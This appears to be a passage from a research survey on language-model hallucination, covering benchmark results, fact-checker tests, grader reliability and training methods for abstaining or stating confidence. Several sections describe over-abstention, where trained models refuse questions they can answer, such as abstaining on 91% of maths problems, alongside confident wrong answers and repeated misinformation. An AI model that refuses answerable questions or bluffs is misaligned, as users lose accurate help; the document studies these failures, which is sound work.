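| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

A true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination here, and a model without web search has to cite its sources from memory, so these rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. The average also combines shares of claims, from the first three columns, with the share of replies that have at least one error, from the code column. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then.

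Search helped a great deal with research and medicine. But it made no clear difference for GPT-5.2-thinking in law or for Opus 4.5 in code, where the small increases could easily be due to chance.

In the subjects that required citations, later replies contained more hallucinations. A model sees the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies appeared again later. A user who asks a follow-up question to check a doubtful claim may therefore get the same bad reference. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, probably because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

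More reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate in law from 46% with no reasoning to 26% at high effort, though the rate was slightly higher at medium effort than at low. More reasoning made almost no difference to Opus 4.5, whose rate stayed between 45% and 46%. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

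Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions, so we can work out how many claims had a bad reference and how many had a good reference that didn't support them.

| Model | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
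| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For GPT-5.2-thinking, though, the share of all claims whose good reference didn't support them hardly changed. Search gave it more good references, so each was more likely to support its claim, but about half still didn't.

A user can catch a citation to a nonexistent paper by searching for its title. It is harder to catch a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, because the user has to read the paper, and most people use an assistant to avoid doing that.

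Part of the problem was that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so a model might see only the abstract and guess the rest. Claude cited far more encyclopedia-style pages than GPT, which more often cited research papers. So Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, not because it read them more carefully.

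Fan and colleagues separately tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions. The models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. This fits the account based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a slightly familiar name is more likely to lead to a wrong answer than an unknown one.

### Google's FACTS tests

Finding information and reporting it faithfully are different skills, and Google's FACTS suite tests them separately. Google DeepMind (2025) launched it in December 2025 with Kaggle, a platform that hosts AI benchmarks and competitions. It has four parts:

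- Parametric, which asks closed-book factual questions
- Search, which requires a model to find information with a search tool and combine it correctly
- Multimodal, which asks about images
- Grounding, which asks for a long answer based on a document in the prompt

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the grounding test. The test gives the model the document it needs to answer, so failures can't be due to missing knowledge or a bad search.

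According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the overall score is the average accuracy across the four parts. Google publishes only some of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test, and Kaggle runs all the evaluations. The top four models at launch scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
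| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor on search, which tests how well a model finds information, but 5 points lower on grounding, which tests how well it sticks to a document it has been given. The 95% margins of error on grounding are about 2 points either way, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

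Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are almost tied overall, but GPT-5 is 14 points ahead on search and 7 behind on closed-book questions. A business whose assistant always searches the web should care more about the last column than the first. Because all four parts are scored by accuracy, the overall score doesn't show whether a model that failed to give a correct answer abstained or made something up.

### Why errors look rarer in ordinary use

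OpenAI measures errors per claim on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. By that measure, GPT-5's reasoning version made 65% fewer errors than o3, but the share of answers containing an error can fall by less. Suppose an older model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a new one gets 3.5% wrong, which is 65% less. If each answer makes 20 claims and the errors are independent, about 88% of the older model's answers contain an error, compared with 51% of the new model's, a reduction of about 42%.

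The choice of questions makes an even bigger difference. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models can have rates as low as about 1% on LongFact without using the web. GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 65% on HalluHard, also without the web. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, while HalluHard's require details that may appear only in the full text of a paper or guideline. HalluHard also requires the right source, so a model fails if it gives a correct fact without the right source.

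Ordinary conversations are closer to LongFact in this respect. Much of what people ask about is common knowledge, and a typical reply has a few difficult claims among many easy ones. If a reply gets 19 easy claims right and one difficult claim wrong, its error rate per claim is 5%, but the error rate would be 100% on a benchmark that tested only the difficult claim.

Some tests based on real conversations don't show how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use, because developers often select difficult conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether replies follow safety rules, based on challenging examples from real use. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The same warning applies to factual questions that a developer picks because earlier models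 got them wrong.

### What web search fixes

Search is most useful for facts that a model never learned, such as the name of an obscure award winner, or that have changed since its training. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5 got about half of the questions right closed-book when Kalai and colleagues tested it, while GPT-5-thinking with web search reached 95.1%, according to Fan and colleagues.

Search can't help if the sources are false. In a 2025 test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, six chatbots repeated a made-up report about the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu. TechBriefly (2025) describes the report as an imitation of the Romanian news outlet Digi24, with AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Several of the chatbots cited the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian propaganda. They reported what the source said accurately, so a checker that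 only compared their answers with the citations would have approved them.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links such failures to developers giving chatbots access to the web and making them decline fewer questions over the previous year. Both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts, but also led them to repeat dangerous falsehoods. When a false story is new, the first websites to cover it may be the ones promoting it, and a chatbot that would once have said it had no information can now cite those sites.

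A model can also misreport a good source. Sims reports in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* that European broadcasters and other news outlets, including the BBC, found errors in around 45% of chatbot responses based on news articles. If a search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or decline to answer.

One remedy is to control what the model searches. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* concludes that a curated database of evidence is currently the most promising approach to automated fact-checking. But somebody has to keep the database up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. Most of the claims in the study were older than the test, so the models might do worse on breaking news.

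### How fact-checkers test chatbots

Fact-checkers have tested chatbots on the topics where sources are newest and least settled. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks (five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*). For the charity's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

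Researchers scored each answer on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The models had more trouble with details that depend on time and place. Some presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied throughout.

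Outdated answers are hard to catch with claim-level checking, because they were once true and a search will often find a page that supports them. A grader has to check the date of the page as well as its content. A rule that applies only in England poses a similar problem, because a page can support the claim even when the user lives elsewhere.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. Asking every day is the more useful part of the design. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer one day in seven has an 86% chance of passing a test that asks only once, but would give about ten wrong answers in ten weeks of daily testing.

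The Open Data Institute (ODI) found similar unreliability with its own benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, which covers questions about public services such as "What is Capital Gains Tax". According to the ODI, the quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a long tail of unreliable ones. A model with a good average score can therefore still give someone an unreliable answer to a tax question.

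In an analysis published on 28 August, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published its own articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. A model may have had no correction to find before Full Fact published its article, but if it still gave misinformation afterwards, either the search missed the article or the model didn't use it properly.

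NPR, the American public broadcaster, got more encouraging results two days later. It worked with NewsGuard to write queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and people can see them without choosing to ask a chatbot.

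In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. The January and August tests used different stories and prompts, so comparing their results doesn't show that chatbots improved a lot. The January test also covered only ten false claims. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its testers play three kinds of user, including one who asks leading questions and one who is trying to produce misinformation. The 28% figure is useful for judging safeguards, but someone who asks a neutral question should expect a different rate.

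### How often are the graders wrong?

People can check the answers to 22 questions by hand, but checking thousands of claims usually requires a language model, which also makes mistakes. To test their grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. This took about ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first.

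The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The HalluHard grader matched their joint verdict on 87.9%, an OpenAI model with web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. All three graders did much better at deciding whether a source existed, with at least 94% agreement. With so few claims, each figure could be off by about 6 points, so the HalluHard grader's lead over SAFE may be partly luck. The students' disagreements also show that it is sometimes hard to decide whether a source supports a claim, even for people who have read the paper.

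Grader errors matter most when the model being tested is good. Suppose a grader misses 10% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. If the model's true error rate is *e*, the grader will report

0.90 × *e* + 0.02 × (1 − *e*)

A model that gets 30% of its claims wrong would have a reported error rate of 28.4%, which is close enough. A model that gets 1% wrong would have a reported rate of 2.9%, mostly made up of true claims that the grader rejected. A model that gets 2% wrong would have a reported rate of 3.8%, so it would appear to make only about 30% more errors than the 1% model when it actually makes twice as many.

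Reference answers can be wrong. About 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, so a model that knew every fact would score around 97%. GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% with search, about 2 points below that. A score much higher than 97% would suggest the model was matching some of the mistakes in the answer key.

Published margins of error usually cover only the random variation in which questions a test includes. FACTS gives margins of about 2 points for most of its scores, but these don't account for a grader that consistently prefers one style of answer. The graders are mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, so Google and OpenAI models are grading other models from their own companies. HalluHard likewise uses an OpenAI model to grade OpenAI's models and their competitors.

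This makes small gaps between models hard to trust, though it doesn't prove favouritism, and an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking. The 0.3-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on FACTS could disappear with a different grader. Search lowered Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard by 30 points, which is almost certainly too large a drop for a change of grader to erase.

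## Can models be made to say "I don't know" at the right times?

A model should abstain when neither its training nor a web search gives it the answer. Developers can encourage this by changing the training examples, changing the rewards, or adding a filter that controls whether the user sees an answer.

A model that abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers, even if it abstains at random. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong. If it abstains on a random half of them, it will get about 20 right and 30 wrong. It then gives half as many wrong answers, but about 60% of its answers are still wrong. A useful remedy has to remove a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

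### Teaching "I don't know" by example

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a model's mistakes to decide which training examples should express doubt. The model first answered every training question once. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, the expression of doubt replaced the answer, much like the "I don't know" labels that Gekhman and colleagues later tested. The main version still trains the model to state facts that are new to it, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful, though it adds "I am unsure" to each one.

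The researchers tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of unanswerable questions. The R-Tuning models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed declining. But because every question was unanswerable, a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Average precision is more informative because it rises when a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. On factual questions from subjects outside the training set, R-Tuning raised average precision from 64 to 77 for the largest model but lowered it from 78 to 75 for the mid-sized one.

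Zhang and colleagues generally got better results when they sorted the questions without checking whether the model's answers were correct. To do this, they asked the model each question ten times and added "I am unsure" to the half with the least consistent answers.

### Labels that go out of date

"I don't know" is the right label for questions a model can't answer, but training changes which questions those are. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the others. The model had given the right option a probability below 50% on some multiple-choice questions, and that probability rose on 69% of them. On open-ended trivia, the model improved on 12% to 23% of the questions it had usually got wrong, depending on the number of training examples. Labels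 assigned before training can therefore teach a model to withhold answers it can now give.

Training labels can also conflict from the start. A model may have nearly the same activations for two questions but get one right and the other wrong. If it is trained to answer the first and abstain on the second, it may learn to abstain on both.

Zhu and colleagues designed a method called CRaFT to reduce both problems. It discards questions that the model got wrong but improved on during a trial run. It then keeps the right answers the model was most certain about and the wrong answers it was least certain about.

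They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and also tested it on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on. The last column for each test is calculated from the other two.

| Training | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Share of answers right | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 67% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 40% |
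| Labels based on mistakes | 45.4% | 13.2% | 77% | 17.2% | 25.6% | 40% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 80% | 19.0% | 27.5% | 41% |

On TriviaQA, both methods made the model's remaining answers more reliable, but it gave about a third fewer right answers. Its net score fell slightly, from 33.6 to 32.6 with CRaFT, so the training is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

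On Natural Questions, the model abstained on more than half of the questions, yet the share of its answers that were right hardly changed. This looks like the result of choosing at random which questions to skip.

### Making a wrong answer worse than no answer

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because the grader scores the model's current answers during training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

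GRPO never reinforces an abstention when only right answers earn a reward. The new reward makes this possible by scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If one of eight attempts at a question is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know", the average score is (1 − 5)/8, or −0.5. The abstentions score half a point above that, so training makes them more likely. If five attempts are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5 and training makes abstaining less likely. The model can therefore learn to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones without anyone labelling which are which.

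These are the same points as in a net score, so the confidence threshold is 50%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the threshold stays at 50% however hard the training questions are. If an abstention earns *r* instead of 0, answering is better only when 2*p* − 1 is above *r*, where *p* is the probability of being right. The threshold then becomes (1 + *r*)/2.

Wei, Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also cut right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. About 63% of the extra abstentions therefore replaced right answers. This is roughly the result expected from the reward, since the threshold for answering rises from 50% to 75% and the model should now withhold answers that fall between the two.

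Developers can also raise the threshold by increasing the penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

### Knowing more or answering less?

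A higher net score can mean that a model answers more questions correctly or that it withholds more wrong answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with and without the documents:

| Training | Without documents: right | Wrong | With documents: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
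| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 56.6% | 19.4% |

Without documents, the model with the three-valued reward gave slightly fewer right answers than before training, so its whole gain in net score came from answering fewer questions. With documents, its share of right answers rose by 8 points. But that share rose even more for the model that got no credit for abstaining, so the improvement came from practice at using the documents, not from learning to abstain.

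The last two rows show the effect of the credit for abstaining, because the rest of the training was the same. With documents, the credit removed about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 4 right ones. Without documents, it removed 41 wrong answers and a similar number of right ones. That is worthwhile for most uses, but Ravikumar argues that training methods like this one will stay isolated until the main benchmarks give credit for abstaining.

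A tester can separate the two kinds of gain more directly by making both models answer every question. A difference in accuracy then reflects what the models can answer, not how cautious they are. To compare only how well they choose when to abstain, the tester can apply different filters to the same set of answers.

### When a model learns to say nothing

Three-valued rewards can also make a model abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that did this early in training and never recovered. Many groups of attempts contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group reinforced abstaining. Once a model abstains on all its attempts at a question, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing more from that question.

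Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why a common safeguard may not prevent this. Suppose a model has a tendency to answer that affects every question. If its answers lose points on average, weakening that tendency raises the reward but also makes the model abstain on questions it can answer.

Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, but the penalty's pull back towards answering weakens when the model rarely answers. If the model answers with probability *a*, both this pull and the push towards not answering are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

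In one test, ten training steps with the reward were enough to make a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions it could still solve. But this collapse isn't certain. The full proof doesn't cover an ordinary chat model, and in the TruthRL experiments, a Qwen model trained without documents still answered about a third of the CRAG questions, although answering all of them would have lost points.

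GRPO can also cancel the effect of the intended penalty when the model rarely answers. It divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If seven attempts are abstentions and one is wrong, a penalty of 4.5 gives the same result as a penalty of 1. The model then learns a threshold of 50% instead of the intended 82%.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always give an answer and its confidence during training. A separate rule can then withhold the less certain answers from users.

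### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way with a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence, but only −0.01 at 10%.

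If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* = *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49, while one with a 20% chance gets 0.04.

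Rewarding calibration alone wouldn't work, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by writing something absurd and giving it 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer removes that incentive, but only because the Brier penalty has a limit. The logarithmic penalty has no limit. Even with the added point, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31 under the logarithmic score, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

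Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B. The training questions came from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They then tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six sets it hadn't been trained on, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

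| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-nothing reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, while accuracy fell by about 1 point. On unfamiliar questions, it more than halved the error compared with the right-or-nothing reward, but the remaining 21-point error is still too large for anyone to take a stated 80% confidence literally. The confidence figures also separated right answers from wrong ones better on these questions, with the AUROC rising from 0.50 (chance) to 0.68.

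The reward mattered more than the instructions. Asking the model trained with the right-or-nothing reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. RLCR's written analysis also made answers longer, averaging 249 tokens compared with 92. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 9 points.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

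A developer who can't retrain a model can still filter its answers. One simple filter, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, withholds an answer if a second attempt disagrees with it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) added a way to choose how much agreement to require.

The model answers a question several times, then judges which of its answers match. The filter picks the answer with the most matches and shows it only if the number of matches reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer needs *n* questions with known answers, called the calibration set. If the highest acceptable error rate is *α*, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

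(wrong answers shown + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the filter may show at most 49 wrong answers. The method then guarantees that the chance of showing a wrong answer to a new question is at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

This guarantee applies only if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. A hospital that calibrates its assistant on textbook questions gets no guarantee for its answers to patients' questions.

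The guarantee also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers displayed. If a filter shows answers to only 10 of 100 questions and 5 of those answers are wrong, it meets the 5% limit even though half of the answers users see are wrong.

Consistent errors are another problem. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time on 8% of the calibration questions, requiring more agreement can't bring the error rate down to 5%. The method can then guarantee that rate only by abstaining on every question.

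### Questions before the answer

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), the model lists the information a question requires and rates its confidence in each item before it answers. If its average confidence is at least 90%, it answers using the items it accepted. Otherwise, it abstains. This takes three calls to the model instead of one.

Şenol tested the method on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Across 11 models, it cut wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of the questions, and the models still answered 87.6%. But right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%. The method removed far more errors than random abstention would have, but it withheld about two right answers for every wrong one it prevented. It is therefore worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about twice the benefit of a right one.

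Telling a model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient takes fewer resources but can also make it too cautious. Hintsanen (2026) ran a small test of older OpenAI models in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*. With this instruction, GPT-4o withheld one of ten answers that the supplied text supported. A filter based partly on the consistency of the model's answers let all ten through. But when two sources contradicted each other, the filter let through seven of ten answers that it should have blocked, because the model had consistently sided with one source.

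### Training the model or training a checker

In October, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with filtering, using Qwen3-14B (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026). They ran each of four versions of reinforcement learning three times. For the filters, the original model wrote all the answers and a checker estimated whether each was right.

The checker that needed fewer resources prompted the original model to judge whether the answer was true, then adjusted the result using 500 graded questions. The other, called a learned selector, was a small add-on to the model, trained on 8,000 of the model's graded answers.

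A right answer earned 1 − *t* points, a wrong one lost *t* and an abstention earned 0, where *t* is the confidence threshold. The table averages scores across the 65% and 85% thresholds, in points per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Answers wrong | Score | Natural Questions: answered | Answers wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
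| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Original model as checker | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
| Always abstains | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

Both checkers judged the same answers, so the selector's advantage can't come from a better answering model. At the 65% threshold on TriviaQA, each approved about 40% of the answers, but 23% of those approved by the original checker were wrong, compared with 16% for the selector. At 85%, the original checker approved only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector approved about a fifth, and 11% of those were wrong.

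The selector also did more than find a better cut-off. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 graded answers only to rescale the original checker's estimates, the score didn't improve.

The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. The differences between versions changed direction from run to run, and the 12 runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for three selectors. One difficulty is that if the model answers in all eight attempts at a question, rather than saying "I don't know", a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the model learns nothing about how cautious to be. However, these runs used only 504 questions, and TruthRL got much better results with a different set-up.

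The automatic grading accepted only answers that matched a listed one. In a reviewed sample of 150 responses, it had marked 40 correct answers wrong. The sample deliberately mixed different kinds of response, so it doesn't give an overall error rate. Correcting these labels hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA.

### Abstaining by topic

On Natural Questions, every method in the October comparison scored below a model that never answers. The selector ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it was overconfident. At the 85% threshold, only about 66% of the answers it approved were graded correct. The researchers had calibrated it on TriviaQA and did not recalibrate it for Natural Questions. A few hundred graded questions from Natural Questions might have corrected much of the overconfidence. A business that deploys a filter can collect such questions from its own users,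 but this is harder for a general assistant, which gets questions on every subject.

Training a model to abstain on one subject can also make it far too cautious on another. After Wei, Yang and colleagues used R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 3% and solved 85%. The R-Tuning result contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' description of the ability to abstain as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks.

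The R-Tuning model seems to have learned to say "I don't know" to a certain kind of question, whether or not it can find the answer. An overall abstention rate can hide this, because a model that abstains on every chemistry question and answers every film question will look selective if it is more accurate on film. To check, a tester can make the model answer a set of questions on one topic, then ask them again and allow it to abstain. If it abstains as often on the questions it got right as on those it got wrong, it is responding to the topic.

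## What should an assistant do when it is unsure, and who pays for its errors?

An assistant that detects its own uncertainty can abstain, answer plainly, answer with a warning (a hedge), ask the user for more information, or search. Its confidence alone isn't enough to decide between these options, because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

Suppose an assistant is 85% sure of its answers to two questions. One user, who is writing a pub quiz, asks what year a song reached number one. Another asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with lithium, which treats bipolar disorder. The assistant's answer is yes, but some painkillers, such as ibuprofen, can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level.

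In this invented example, a right answer is worth 1 point to either user. A wrong one costs the quiz writer 1 point and the patient 50. A hedge prompts the user to check, which takes 0.3 points' worth of effort and catches 80% of mistakes. A search costs 0.3 points in waiting and makes the assistant 99% likely to be right. These are the average scores:

| Choice | Song | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|
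| Answer plainly | 0.70 | −6.65 |
| Hedge | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Search, then answer | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The assistant should just answer the question about the song. For the painkiller question, searching is the best choice and a plain answer is by far the worst. If the assistant can't search, it should abstain and send the user to a pharmacist.

That last step assumes that abstaining does no harm, which the NOHARM results on medical omissions make doubtful. If the patient lost 1 point when the assistant withheld the answer, hedging would score slightly higher. The direction of the answer matters too. If the assistant were 85% sure that the combination was *dangerous*, it should say so at once, because a mistaken warning usually does much less harm than a mistaken reassurance.

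Asking is best when the user has the missing information. Pareto's *Frontier Thinking* gives the example of a user who asks, "Is my muscle weakness a symptom of hyperthyroidism?" A model replies that muscle weakness is a common symptom of the disease. This is true, but the user asked about their own weakness, and a model could be certain of the medical fact while having almost no idea what is causing it. It could ask whether a doctor has diagnosed hyperthyroidism and what other symptoms the user has.

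### What developers say they want

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

An assistant can't choose directly from this list, because it doesn't know whether its answer is right. To weigh the outcomes, it needs to know how much better each one is than the next. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1. An assistant that is 60% sure would average 0.28 by hedging and 0.20 by answering confidently, so it should hedge. If the two wrong outcomes are worth −10 and −20 instead, hedging averages about −3.5, so the assistant should abstain. Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking. The Model Spec calls for more caution when the stakes are high, but it leaves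 the model to judge how much.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to be calibrated, which means acknowledging uncertainty and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. Hedging a well-known fact to avoid blame would therefore break this rule, as would bluffing. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi also lists being forthright, or volunteering information the user would want, as a part of honesty. Answering only "I don't know" can fall short of this even when it is accurate.

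Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules can lead to different assessments of the same reply. If Claude says it is about 70% sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong, it may have fully followed Anthropic's rule, but the reply is the second-worst outcome in OpenAI's ranking.

Neither document is evidence of what the models do. Claude Opus 4.5 was far more cautious than GPT-5 on SimpleQA, but Claude Fable 5.1, released after the constitution, still guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer.

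### How people read a hedge

A hedge helps only if it changes what the reader does. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. Some could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, with or without expressions of uncertainty.

When the system's answers used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, perhaps because they can sound like a comment on the state of medical knowledge rather than on the answer itself.

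Since accuracy rose overall, any loss from people rejecting right answers must have been smaller than the gain from rejecting wrong ones. That balance depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose hedging every answer makes 20% fewer people follow a wrong answer and 5% fewer follow a right one. If half of 100 answers are wrong, hedging prevents 10 mistakes but leads people to reject 2.5 right answers. If only 5 are wrong, it prevents 1 mistake but leads people to reject almost 5 right answers. As models improve, hedging every answer becomes a worse policy, and an assistant has to save its warnings for the answers it doubts.

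Selective warnings should work, since people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were better at telling whether answers were right when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. They thought an answer was more likely to be right if it opened with "I am sure" than if it opened with "I am not sure". But they relied on the wording whether or not it was justified, so an assistant that writes "I am sure" without grounds will mislead them more than one that doesn't state its confidence.

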